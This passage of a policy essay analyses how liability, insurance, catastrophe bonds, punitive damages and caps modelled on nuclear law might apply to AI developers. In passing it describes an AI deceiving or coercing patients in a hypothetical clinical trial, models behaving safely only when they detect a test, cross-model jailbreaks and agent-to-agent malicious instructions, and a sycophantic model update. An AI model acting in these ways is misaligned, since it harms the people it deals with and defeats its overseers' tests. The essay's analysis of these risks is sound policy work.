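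AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who receives it. This protects the money while the case goes on, but victims still have to wait. Someone independent would also need access to the developer's records, because otherwise the developer may be the only one who can tell that the failure happened.

The coupon would at least give outsiders a market price for AI risk. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. Investors may also stay away because they don't understand the product, or because they don't want to lose money on it just as their technology shares collapse. They could offset that second risk by betting against those shares, but the cost of doing so would push the coupon up. A 12% coupon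 would cover investors' losses even if a catastrophe happened about every eight years, while the proposal assumes closer to one every fifty years. As with nuclear premiums, much of the price doesn't reflect the odds of a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues add that someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing each developer before the bonds could sell.

### Punitive damages for near misses

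Mutuals, residual liability and catastrophe bonds pay out after a disaster, so none can deter one that leaves nobody to pay. Weil would make developers pay for that danger earlier, when a system does a smaller harm that shows it could have done much worse. A court would award the victims compensation and add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil calls this pulling the liability forward.

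The punitive damages would apply only to risks too large to insure. Weil told AXRP that existing policies seem to stop at around $10 billion, and that courts could start from a low threshold like that. A developer that proved it could buy $100 billion of coverage would raise the threshold to that amount, so the rule would also give developers a reason to insure.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them into taking part, and they fall ill. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, or it would not have released it. Suppose that releasing it created a one in a million chance of human extinction. Each patient's punitive award would be

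*N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the patient's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total loss the developer should expect to compensate. *E*ₚ measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk, and *E*ₐ is the average for all the injuries the system causes. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the patient's risk also halve the risk of extinction, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk of extinction by only 10%.

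If extinction is again a loss of $8 quadrillion and its chance is one in a million, *N* is $8 billion. If ten patients each suffer $4 million of harm and their injuries are equally revealing, each receives $4 million in compensation and $800 million in punitive damages, a tenth of *N*.

The last part of the formula discourages developers from fixing only the visible harms. A patient hurt by a simple arithmetic mistake might receive a tenth as much as one hurt by a system's deception, because better arithmetic would do little to prevent extinction. The developer would therefore save far more by making a system that doesn't deceive people.

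The example leaves out a problem that arises when warnings are rare. Weil wants a developer to expect, before it releases a system, to pay about as much as the harm it risks. The formula achieves this if *C*ₜ is the loss the developer should have expected at that time. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ by adding up the harm the system has actually done.

These can be very different numbers. Suppose the system had only a one in ten chance of harming any patients before someone withdrew it. The developer would then face a one in ten chance of paying $8 billion, so its expected payment would be $800 million, a tenth of what Weil intends. Using the expected loss of $4 million for *C*ₜ corrects this, but raises the total award to $80 billion. The less likely a warning is, the larger the award has to be, until the developer can't pay that either. Weil acknowledges that liability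 works badly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning.

Trout has four objections to the plan. First, he argues that it would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Second, the harms that accompany uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Third, courts would estimate the connection between those harms and the risks inconsistently, without using all the available information. Fourth, a developer facing such an unclear threat might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety.

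Weil had addressed some of these points on the AXRP podcast before Trout's paper appeared. The legal objection is serious. Weil said on the podcast that current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and limits how far they can exceed compensation. In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so courts would probably not accept Weil's sums without a major change in the law.

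Weil would use safety tests to find the connections between small harms and large ones. Evaluators could estimate whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe and, if so, how likely it would be to do so. This is a reasonable start, but those estimates would be as uncertain as the ones in Trout's survey of experts.

Weil is less worried about inconsistent juries. A developer makes its decisions before any trial, so it responds to the award it expects on average, and random errors should cancel out. That holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $8 billion, but juries are equally likely to give nothing or $16 billion. The average is correct, but a developer with $10 billion can't pay the full $16 billion, so it expects to lose only $5 billion. Unpredictable juries would therefore weaken the incentive most for poorer developers.

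Weil's argument does not really answer the objection about lawyers. The punitive award would depend on contested estimates of tiny probabilities, and lawyers who persuaded the jury to halve one of them would save the developer $4 billion. Trout's alternative is the government fee, which a developer would pay before training and could plan for. Developers would still have a reason to argue about the odds, but they would argue before a panel of experts instead of a jury.

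Punitive damages would also make insurance harder to sell. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether the law should restrict them, to make developers easier to insure, or expand them, as Weil wants. One way to expand them without making developers harder to insure would be to exclude punitive damages from the insurance, so that developers paid them from their own funds.

### Which of these plans works as a bond?

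A bond, meaning money a developer can forfeit, should make the developer more careful and give other people a reason to trust it. The plans differ a good deal on both points.

| Plan | Whose money is lost | Set aside before any harm? | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover from a mutual | Mostly the developers', shared between them | Yes, if the mutual holds enough capital | The premium, if the law makes it public |
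| Compulsory cover from a joint underwriting association | The insurers' | Yes, if the insurers hold enough capital | The premium, if the law makes it public |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer's, then its rivals' | No | The risk scores, if anyone publishes them |
| Catastrophe bonds | The investors' | Yes, in full | The coupon and the safety index |
| Punitive damages | The responsible developer's | No | Evidence at trial, unless the case settles |

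None of the plans makes a developer set aside a large sum that it alone would lose. The mutual comes closest, and would come closer if it required a deductible held in escrow. Punitive damages put the most pressure on the responsible developer, but only if it still has the money when the court rules.

A voluntary deposit could help outsiders distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which a compulsory deposit can't do. Suppose a developer offers to forfeit $10 billion if its model causes a catastrophe. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the offer costs the developer an average of $10 million a year, plus the cost of tying up the money. At 1%, the average rises to $100 million. The promise therefore costs a careful developer less than a careless one. But an overconfident developer that puts its risk at 0.1% when it is really 1% will make the promise just as readily as a careful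 one, and overconfident developers may be the most dangerous.

If the law makes every developer carry the same $2 billion of cover, having it shows only that the developer has obeyed the law. Outsiders could learn more from the price. If a mutual charged one developer 6% and another 10%, they would know which one the inspectors trusted more. The difference would still reveal little about extreme disasters. Weil would therefore also make insurers publish their assessments of the risk and hold them liable for false ones. Developers that owned their own mutual might well resist this, since even INPO usually keeps its safety scores private.

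## Where does the nuclear comparison break down?

Most plans for AI liability borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress wrote for nuclear power stations. Reddy makes the case for doing so in an online essay on liability and AI safety. Both industries consist of a few large companies, and a single disaster in either could cost more than the company responsible is worth. The nuclear scheme gave insurers and rival operators a reason to watch each plant, and Reddy thinks something similar could work for AI under certain conditions. Trout argued in 2024 that AI's risks look as large and uncertain as those of early nuclear power.

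Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is more doubtful. Tran sorts risks by how complicated they are and how long the response to them takes. A reactor accident is fairly simple, because everyone knows where it happened and who lives nearby, although the response can take decades. AI can cause every kind of harm, from a chatbot's false bribery allegation against an Australian mayor to a sudden financial crash or a slow decline in the reliability of public information. This is a good reason to keep a nuclear-style law narrow, since it suits sudden disasters with identifiable victims.

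Reddy and Tran both overstate the Act's protections. Reddy describes a government backstop behind the operators' pool, but large reactors have had none since 1982. Tran writes that the 1957 Act imposed strict liability on operators, but it left that question to state law. The waivers that come close to strict liability date from 1966 and apply only after the most serious releases. Tran also treats the original federal layer as a guarantee of last resort, but it stopped at $500 million. An AI law that fell short of full, no-fault compensation would therefore be no weaker than the Price-Anderson Act.

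### Tracing harm to its source

After a reactor accident, the source of the radiation is known. Channelling claims to the operator and waiving legal defences both depend on this. Victims struggle instead to prove that the release caused their own illness.

AI could reverse the difficulty, making the harm obvious but its source hard to trace. People infected with an engineered virus would know they were ill, but not that its maker had asked an AI model for help. Reddy points out that each step between a model's output and the harm makes it harder to hold the developer legally responsible. Even a technically skilled victim may not find the source without help. According to CSIS, Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been breached five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible, and OpenAI has not agreed to hand over a full log of what the models did.

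Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 1.5%. If an attack then happens, the chance that the model caused it is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one in three. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the developer would win every time, even though its model had raised the risk by half. Lawsuits over leukaemia near nuclear plants can fail for the same reason.

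Reddy suggests statutory presumptions, under which a court would assume that the model caused the harm. If the presumption were rebuttable, the developer would rebut it here by showing a two-in-three chance that the attack would have happened anyway. If it were not, the developer would pay for the whole attack, three times its fair share. A better rule would charge the developer a third of the loss. It would then expect to pay 1.5% × ⅓ = 0.5% of the loss each year, which is the risk it added. But someone would have to estimate both percentages, and the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

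Better records would help settle disputes about what a model did. Trout and colleagues want safety standards to require the logs investigators would need, and want insurers to demand a structured report on the causes before settling a major claim. They don't expect goodwill to be enough, because lawyers in cyber insurance have sometimes suppressed findings that could prove negligence. Requiring logs also won't help if a criminal runs a private copy of the model and keeps none.

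Tran notes that the international nuclear conventions hold operators liable even for terrorist attacks on their plants, because whoever runs a plant is best placed to protect it. A statute could likewise hold AI developers liable even when a criminal is involved. The reasoning is weaker for AI, though, because a developer can guard its own computers but has limited control over what millions of customers do with its model.

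Tran also worries about harms such as algorithmic bias and cultural erosion, which may build up over years without any accident for a regulator to declare. Many countries in the Paris Convention, the main western European agreement on nuclear liability, allow for delayed harm by giving people thirty years to claim for injuries. But those claimants can still point to a release of radioactive material. Slow AI harms may have no such event, so they are better left to other laws.

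### When one model runs everywhere

The operators' pool works because an accident at one plant normally leaves the others in business, though this is not guaranteed even for nuclear power. After Fukushima, as Trout notes, nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for several years, so companies that had done nothing wrong also lost income. But the fault itself did not spread from plant to plant.

Copies of an AI model are identical, so they all share any defect. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold about 80% of the market for the models that other companies build on. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later because many people found that it flattered them and could reinforce delusions. A similar mistake in a model that prescribes drugs or moves money could do damage in thousands of places before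 anyone noticed.

CSIS sees an important limit on the comparison because Price-Anderson covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator, whereas businesses have built AI into millions of processes and have no regulator in common. This objection is strong against a scheme that insures those businesses, but much weaker against one that sends every claim to the developer, because frontier developers are few and well known.

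The law would still have to define what counts as one accident. Suppose one defect causes 10,000 losses of $5 million each, or $50 billion in all. In the illustrative scheme with five developers, a single accident of that size would cost the insurers $2 billion and the developers' pool $48 billion. If each loss counted as a separate accident, none would be large enough to reach the pool, and the insurers would owe the whole $50 billion unless their policies also had an overall limit. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to specify in advance when many losses count as one event. The nuclear definition, "any occurrence", would leave that to the courts.

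Trout and colleagues also give some reasons for reassurance: each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most companies that build on these models keep a rival's model ready as a backup, and developers patch defects quickly. A backup protects a hospital from an outage, but not from prescriptions that a faulty model has already written. Fast patching is more useful because it limits how long a defect can do harm. With asbestos, by contrast, people breathed in the fibres for years before insurers saw the claims.

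Pooling losses across developers doesn't help much if all their models share the same weakness. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that defeat safeguards across many models, and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, though none has yet caused a major loss. Suppose a shared weakness leads to a disaster at each of the pool's five developers, and each disaster costs the pool $50 billion. Every developer would owe $10 billion towards each disaster, or $50 billion in total, so the pool would leave each one paying as much as if it had covered only its own disaster.

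AI agents from different developers could also cause a disaster together. Trading algorithms have set off sudden market crashes by reacting to one another, and large populations of AI agents might cause similar failures even if no single agent is defective. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time. Under a rule that sends all claims to one company, it is unclear which company would be liable. Congress could divide the damages by market share, but then a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same share.

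### Losses too large for anyone to pay

A reactor accident could cost far more than the Act provides for. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that released a significant amount of radioactive material and caused losses of more than $240 billion, about 15 times the cap for a single accident.

A reactor core holds a fixed amount of radioactive material, which thins out as it spreads, so an accident would leave most of the country physically unharmed, with working courts, banks and tax collection. Every payment under Price-Anderson depends on this, because the insurers, the other operators and Congress all pay after the accident.

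An AI disaster could weaken the companies that are supposed to pay for it. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster causing only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slump. They also say that the leading AI companies have produced roughly three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT appeared. A collapse in those companies' shares would hurt even insurers that had never sold AI cover, because insurers invest their reserves in the same markets.

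A government can borrow, tax or print money when private companies fail, but this has limits too. Suppose a pandemic or a war did $50 trillion of damage, more than the United States produces in a year. The government could print that much money, but doing so would not create the doctors, factories and food that the victims needed. Compensation moves resources from people who still have them to people who have lost theirs, so it can do very little when nearly everyone has lost theirs, and nothing after human extinction.

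The threat of liability also cannot make developers more careful about extinction risk. In Shavell's model, a firm weighs the cost of care against *p*(*x*) × min(*L*, *A*), the chance of an accident multiplied by the damages the firm would pay, which are the smaller of the harm *L* and its assets *A*. After an extinction, no one could collect damages, so that term is zero however large *L* is. The firm's owners would lose their lives and everything they had with or without liability, so it gives them no additional reason to be careful.

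An AI founder's own fear of death is not an adequate substitute for liability. A founder might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying to build a great invention, much as some climbers do to reach a summit. If the danger is extinction, that decision exposes 8 billion other people to the same risk, for an expected 800,000 deaths. A founder who weighs only the danger to himself ignores almost all of the harm.

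For this kind of loss, only measures that take effect beforehand can work. Trout's fee on training runs is one. Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents are another, but only if a smaller accident comes first. A regulator could also block the training run or the release.

Supporters of a nuclear-style scheme can reply that it was never meant to cover extinction, which Trout's 2024 liability plan leaves aside. Carpenter and colleagues point out that many AI disasters would do familiar kinds of damage, since the cost of a bioweapon or a large cyberattack does not depend on whether AI helped. The reply is fair, and the scheme would still be useful for disasters costing billions or hundreds of billions of dollars.

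Inspectors looking for the causes of a $10 billion accident could also come across a flaw that would have led to something much worse. But their employer would have no financial reason to pay them to look for dangers that appear only in the worst case.

### Estimating the odds

Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by working through the plant part by part. Suppose a cooling pump and its backup each fail one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the overall chance of losing them rises to about 1 in 900. An estimate that left out the flood would be far too low, but other engineers can check the list of possible causes and add what is missing.

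Insurers can use this knowledge to charge more to insure a dangerous plant than a safe one. Nobody can yet break an AI model down in the same way, because developers train models instead of assembling them from parts with known failure rates. Reddy adds that reactor designs were relatively stable, while AI systems change quickly.

The dangers surrounding AI also change quickly. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Gallagher Re also concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to some of them.

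Unlike a reactor valve, an AI model may behave differently during a test, which would also make inspection less reliable. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 90% of the flawed models and passes every sound one. A model that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If flawed models detect the test half the time and behave safely when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and the chance rises to 5.8%. An insurer that relied on the 1.1% figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

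Insurers have found ways to model other disasters without much historical data. Trout lists physical models of hurricanes, network models of cyberattacks and epidemiological models of disease. Carpenter and colleagues propose copying an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and nearly all the insurers in the programme must estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash and an assumption about how soon the cloud service recovers. The whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

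An AI version of the exercise would be cheap and probably worth having, but it would not be enough to set a premium. That requires estimating both how likely an attack is and how much it would cost, and the exercise estimates only the cost, because its scenario assumes the attack has happened. It would be more helpful in deciding how much money a scheme should have available.

The early nuclear pools showed that insurance can be compulsory even when risk estimates are poor, but poor estimates make it hard to charge careful developers less. Reddy hopes that standard safety tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually let insurers tell developers apart.

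### Licences and inspectors

Every large reactor in the operators' pool has a federal licence, and an operator that fails to pay its share can lose that licence. Insurers also learn a good deal about each plant from the NRC's inspections. As of December 2026, nobody needs a federal licence to train or release a frontier model in the United States.

The federal government does have other powers. CSIS reports that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Carpenter and colleagues say that the announcement of an earlier Mythos model led even some relatively laissez-faire people in government and think tanks to consider requiring approval before release. Since July, Illinois has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these gives AI insurers the support that the NRC gives nuclear insurers.

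AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The Forum's members can ignore it without losing a licence or the insurance they need to operate.

Congress could create a much narrower permission than a nuclear licence. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two examples. US airlines must carry liability insurance, or set aside enough money to cover claims, and file proof with the Department of Transportation. Companies that launch rockets need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, which estimates the largest loss each launch would probably cause. The company must carry insurance for that amount of damage to outsiders, up to $500 million or whatever the market sells at a reasonable price. The government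 may pay up to $1.5 billion more, adjusted for inflation since 1988, and the company owes the rest.

An AI agency could set the required insurance for each training run or release in a similar way. Its estimate of the probable loss would be much less certain than one for a rocket, but the agency would at least have the power to stop an uninsured developer.

Reddy suggests that AI rules should follow nuclear regulation by covering companies rather than individual products. But nuclear regulation covers both, because the NRC licenses each reactor and Price-Anderson divides the bill according to the number of reactors. Licensing the company may still suit AI better, since a developer might replace a model before an agency finished reviewing it.

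### Models that nobody can recall

A utility can shut down its reactor, and a developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it in much the same way. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who downloads them can keep a working copy for good and may be able to train away its safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a related argument about weapons policy, that AI lacks inputs that governments can keep out of other people's hands.

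This makes it harder to decide who should pay. Tran describes a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can sue the local company, which may have little money. The law is unsettled on whether they can also sue the American developer. Nuclear law could send claims to the operator partly because operators were large companies. Tran doubts that the small firms at the end of an AI supply chain could carry the same burden.

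One option is to make the developer pay for the risk when it releases a model's weights. If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, the expected loss is $50 million a year. When the developer can withdraw the model, an insurer can charge one year at a time and stop when the model is retired. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the risk has no end date. Over 20 years the expected loss would be about $1 billion, and the developer might go out of business long before then.

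Ordinary liability policies fit this risk badly. Trout explains that some policies cover any harm done during their term, however late the claim arrives. This is how insurers came to owe huge sums for asbestos exposures from decades earlier. Other policies cover only claims made during the term, so victims who claim later would get nothing. A law could require developers to pay into a permanent fund before they publish. A rich company could afford that, but the requirement might amount to a ban for a university or a start-up.

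National borders are a further problem. Tran points out that nuclear liability has two main international systems, the Paris and Vienna conventions, which worked separately until the late 1980s. Until then, an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically give victims in the other a claim. The Paris system now requires at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million of national money and €300 million jointly from its member countries. Similar minimums for AI could shut out poorer countries, and Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make any agreement harder.

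American law could require a foreign developer to carry insurance as a condition of selling to American customers, but it would have little power over one that posted its model weights online for free.

An international fund could pay victims without settling who was responsible. Tran's example is the no-fault scheme for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines, which operated even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Tran notes that the case for public funding was much stronger for vaccines than it is for commercial AI. A fund would also do little to improve safety if every developer paid into it at the same rate. Trout criticizes the US oil spill fund on these grounds, since most of its money comes from a fixed tax on each barrel.

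### Which differences could a better law deal with?

| Difference | Part of the nuclear scheme at risk | Could better drafting meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No federal licence | Enforcement of the duty to insure | Yes, if Congress creates a narrow licence |
| Harm that is hard to trace | Sending all claims to one company | Mostly, through compulsory logs and rules for uncertain causes |
| Failures in many places at once | The industry's shared pool | Partly, by defining what counts as one accident |
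| Odds that nobody can estimate | Premiums that reward care | Partly, since cover can have a limit, but prices would stay crude |
| Models that nobody can recall | The operator's control over the hazard | Only for developers within the law's reach |
| Losses beyond anyone's means | All payment after the accident | No |

A pool that relied on developers' promises to pay later would still fail if they all shared a weakness. Congress could require them to set the money aside in advance, outside the AI industry, so that it would survive a collapse in their share prices. But if investors wanted a 5% return, holding $50 billion this way would cost $2.5 billion a year, minus any interest the fund's safe assets earned.

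The scheme fails completely if the developer is abroad and has already released its model weights, or if the disaster leaves nobody able to pay. Price-Anderson offers no solution to either problem. For the worst losses, the closer nuclear precedent is the NRC's power to refuse a licence before a reactor starts operating.

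## Should Congress grant AI developers a liability cap?

The Price-Anderson Act caps reactor operators' liability to the public. In exchange, operators must buy insurance, contribute to the cost of accidents at one another's plants, give up several legal defences after a serious radioactive release, and run each reactor under a federal licence that the NRC can revoke.

Congress imposed those duties gradually. Operators already needed a licence in 1957, and the new law required little more than the insurance and a small fee. Congress added the waivers in 1966 and the pooled payments in 1975. Because the Act had expiry dates, Congress could raise what operators might owe each time it renewed the law, in 1975, 1988 and 2005. Congress would give up that leverage if it granted AI developers a cap with no expiry date.

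No federal statute yet imposes any of these duties on AI developers. If Congress granted only a liability cap, developers would get the benefit that reactor operators got without taking on any duties in return.

### Cap, immunity, safe harbour and backstop

Arguments about "liability protection" often mix up four things. A cap limits a developer's liability to a fixed sum. An immunity removes its liability for some kinds of claim. A safe harbour is an immunity the developer has to earn, for instance by publishing and following a safety plan. A backstop is public money for losses above some amount, and it need not reduce what the developer owes.

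Suppose a developer does $100 billion of harm and is rich enough to pay for all of it.

| Protection | Developer pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | Nobody |
| Cap of $20 billion | $20 billion | Victims, $80 billion |
| Immunity | Nothing | Victims, $100 billion |
| Safe harbour | Nothing if it took the required steps, otherwise $100 billion | Victims, if it took the steps |
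| Cap of $20 billion with a backstop above it | $20 billion | Taxpayers, $80 billion |

The 1957 Act capped liability for nuclear accidents and provided a government backstop, while large reactors today have only the cap. After Fukushima, Japan's government provided a backstop without capping the operator's liability.

### Would insurance be unaffordable without a cap?

In the 2024 paper on liability, Trout argues that premiums for catastrophic AI risk would be prohibitive unless the law capped developers' liability. But each insurance policy already limits what the insurer pays, so a liability cap far above that limit should hardly change the premium.

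The cap would matter more if developers had to insure their whole liability, but the $200 billion cap that Trout mentions would still be much too high to make cover affordable. No insurer has that much cover to sell. At 6 to 10% a year, the rate Trout later estimated for a far smaller policy, $200 billion of cover would cost $12 billion to $20 billion a year, or 18 to 30% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

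However, a US insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle a claim within the policy limit can end up owing more than the limit. Congress could protect insurers from that risk without reducing what the developer owes.

Trout has a better argument for making the developer the only company that victims can sue. This rule reduces litigation. It also stops one accident from producing claims on a dozen companies' policies, so insurers can commit more money to the industry, as they did with the nuclear pools. But Congress could adopt this rule without capping the developer's liability.

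### Does bankruptcy make a cap harmless?

Victims can't collect more than a developer has. Trout therefore sees little harm in a cap well above that amount, provided the developer also has to carry insurance. In Shavell's notation, a developer with assets *A* that does damage *L* under a cap of *K* pays

min(*L*, *A*, *K*).

If *K* is larger than *A*, the cap changes nothing. If *K* is smaller, the developer may keep money that victims would otherwise have received. On this reasoning, any benefit to victims comes from the insurance rather than the cap.

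Even a cap above the developer's cash could hurt victims if the developer went bankrupt. In the earlier example of a $500 billion catastrophe, the victims received $250 billion of Anthropic's remaining $350 billion, and the companies that sell it computing power, which had claims of $200 billion, received the other $100 billion. A $200 billion cap would make the victims' claim equal to the suppliers', so each group would get $175 billion, which is $75 billion less for the victims and $75 billion more for the suppliers.

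A developer's wealth can also change much faster than the law. Congress left the nuclear cap at $560 million for 31 years. If Anthropic's cash doubled to $262 billion, a $200 billion cap that previously made no difference could save the company $62 billion. Congress could instead tie the cap to each developer's assets, but a cap that always exceeds what the developer can pay would have almost no effect.

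### Would liability above $200 billion make developers more careful?

Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would mainly reduce activity, because spending on safety responds only weakly to the size of very rare losses. The paper doesn't estimate how spending responds, and it uses $200 billion as an example without calculating the figure.

Suppose a new model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Another month of testing would halve that chance but cost the developer $1 billion in delayed sales. The testing would reduce society's expected losses by $2.5 billion. Under a $200 billion cap, it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $500 million, so the developer releases the model now. It would wait only if it stood to lose more than $400 billion in a catastrophe.

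A company that could lose only Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would release the model with or without the cap, but a company that could lose $500 billion would wait unless there were a cap. So Trout may be right about today's developers but wrong about richer ones.

The extra month also shows how hard it is to separate care from activity, since it means both more testing and less business. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers need to slow down so that safety work can keep up. If that is right, a rule that only made developers do less would still have some value. Trout counts lower activity as a drawback because AI benefits many people besides the companies that build it. That argument is fair for a model that helps doctors, but weaker for a race to release the next model a month sooner.

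Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This suggests that developers could take much more care, but it doesn't show that a larger possible penalty would make them do so.

Damage could plausibly reach $200 billion. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

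### A cap is worth most to the riskiest developer

A liability cap is an odd way to support an industry because it helps the most dangerous companies most. Suppose a developer can choose between two designs. The risky one has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the safer one has a 0.01% chance. The developer can afford the full $100 billion.

| | Risky design | Safer design |
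|---|---|---|
| Expected liability without a cap | $100 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Expected liability with a $20 billion cap | $20 million a year | $2 million a year |
| Value of the cap to the developer | $80 million a year | $8 million a year |

If the safer design costs $50 million a year more to run, a developer with no cap will choose it, because it saves $90 million in expected liability. With the cap, the safer design saves only $18 million, so the developer will choose the risky design.

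A tax credit would avoid this problem, since Congress could pay the same amount for either design. Insurance premiums could offset part of the cap's effect if insurers could tell the designs apart. But an insurer with $2 billion at stake would charge only for the difference in risk to that amount and ignore the other $98 billion.

### Does the industry need encouragement?

The strongest reason for the nuclear cap in 1957 was that utilities said they would not go ahead without protection, whereas AI developers already have. Anthropic warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and its shares still rose on their first day of trading.

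Developers are also much richer than the utilities were, even relative to the size of the cap. In Duke Power, an expert estimated that the company could pay about $200 million, so the $560 million cap was 2.8 times that amount. A cap 2.8 times Anthropic's cash would be about $367 billion, nearly twice Trout's figure.

Some politicians would answer that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed this at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). They were arguing about AI regulation in general, but this could also support a cap, because a Chinese developer that never sells to Americans has little reason to worry about American courts.

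How much a cap would help in that race depends on the odds of a disaster. At a 0.1% chance a year of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected liability is $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is too little to slow the company down. At a 5% chance, it is $5 billion, or about 7% of revenue, which might slow it down, but a risk that high is a good reason to slow down.

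Fear of ruin can deter a company even when the odds of disaster are low, as it seems to have done in 1956. It could deter a large company with other profitable businesses, such as Google, more than it deters a start-up with little to lose. Trout notes that legal scholars are unsure how far liability would discourage innovation in AI.

### Who would pay the victims?

Supporters of a nuclear-style law can reply that victims need someone who can pay, and that an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. This reply's strength depends on which developer causes the harm. The table compares ordinary law, assuming the victims win in court, with the earlier illustrative scheme, in which insurance and five developers provide up to $52 billion.

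| Accident | Victims get under ordinary law | Victims get under the capped scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $3 billion does $40 billion of harm | $3 billion | $40 billion |
| A developer with $131 billion does $100 billion of harm | $100 billion | $52 billion |

The scheme leaves the start-up's victims far better off and the rich developer's victims far worse off. But the start-up's victims gain from the insurance and the pool, neither of which requires capping what the responsible developer owes.

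The remaining argument for a cap is political. Developers might fight a compulsory pool less hard if they got a cap in return, and a pool with a cap may be better than neither. But Congress has the power to require a pool without granting a cap, and developers can't threaten to stay out of the business as the utilities did.

### What Bessent refused and what developers wanted

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the US government's most prominent opponent of liability protection. On 15 September 2026 he told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI companies "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was to hold the companies responsible, and urged both houses not to give them "a blank check on liability", as Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

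Senator Anderson had worried about "a blank check" too, in 1956, but he meant an unlimited promise of public money.

About a week after the hearing, Bessent told CNBC that a company couldn't warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to relieve it of the liability. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said that developers "can slow down any time they want to", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

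Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have asked for something much narrower. Bracken notes that his plan for slowing down included a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. An agreement among competitors to slow down could break competition law, so the waiver would most likely protect them from antitrust charges. It would not stop the victims of a catastrophe from suing.

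Bessent's description fits OpenAI better. Bracken reports that the company had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI. Such a state law would protect developers less than a federal one, because people harmed elsewhere could often sue under another state's law.

Developers have offered to take on some of the duties that reactor operators accepted. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This resembles nuclear inspection, but it doesn't provide money to compensate victims.

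A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In November, Amodei wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will delay it if they see signs of trouble, either by choice or because the law makes them.

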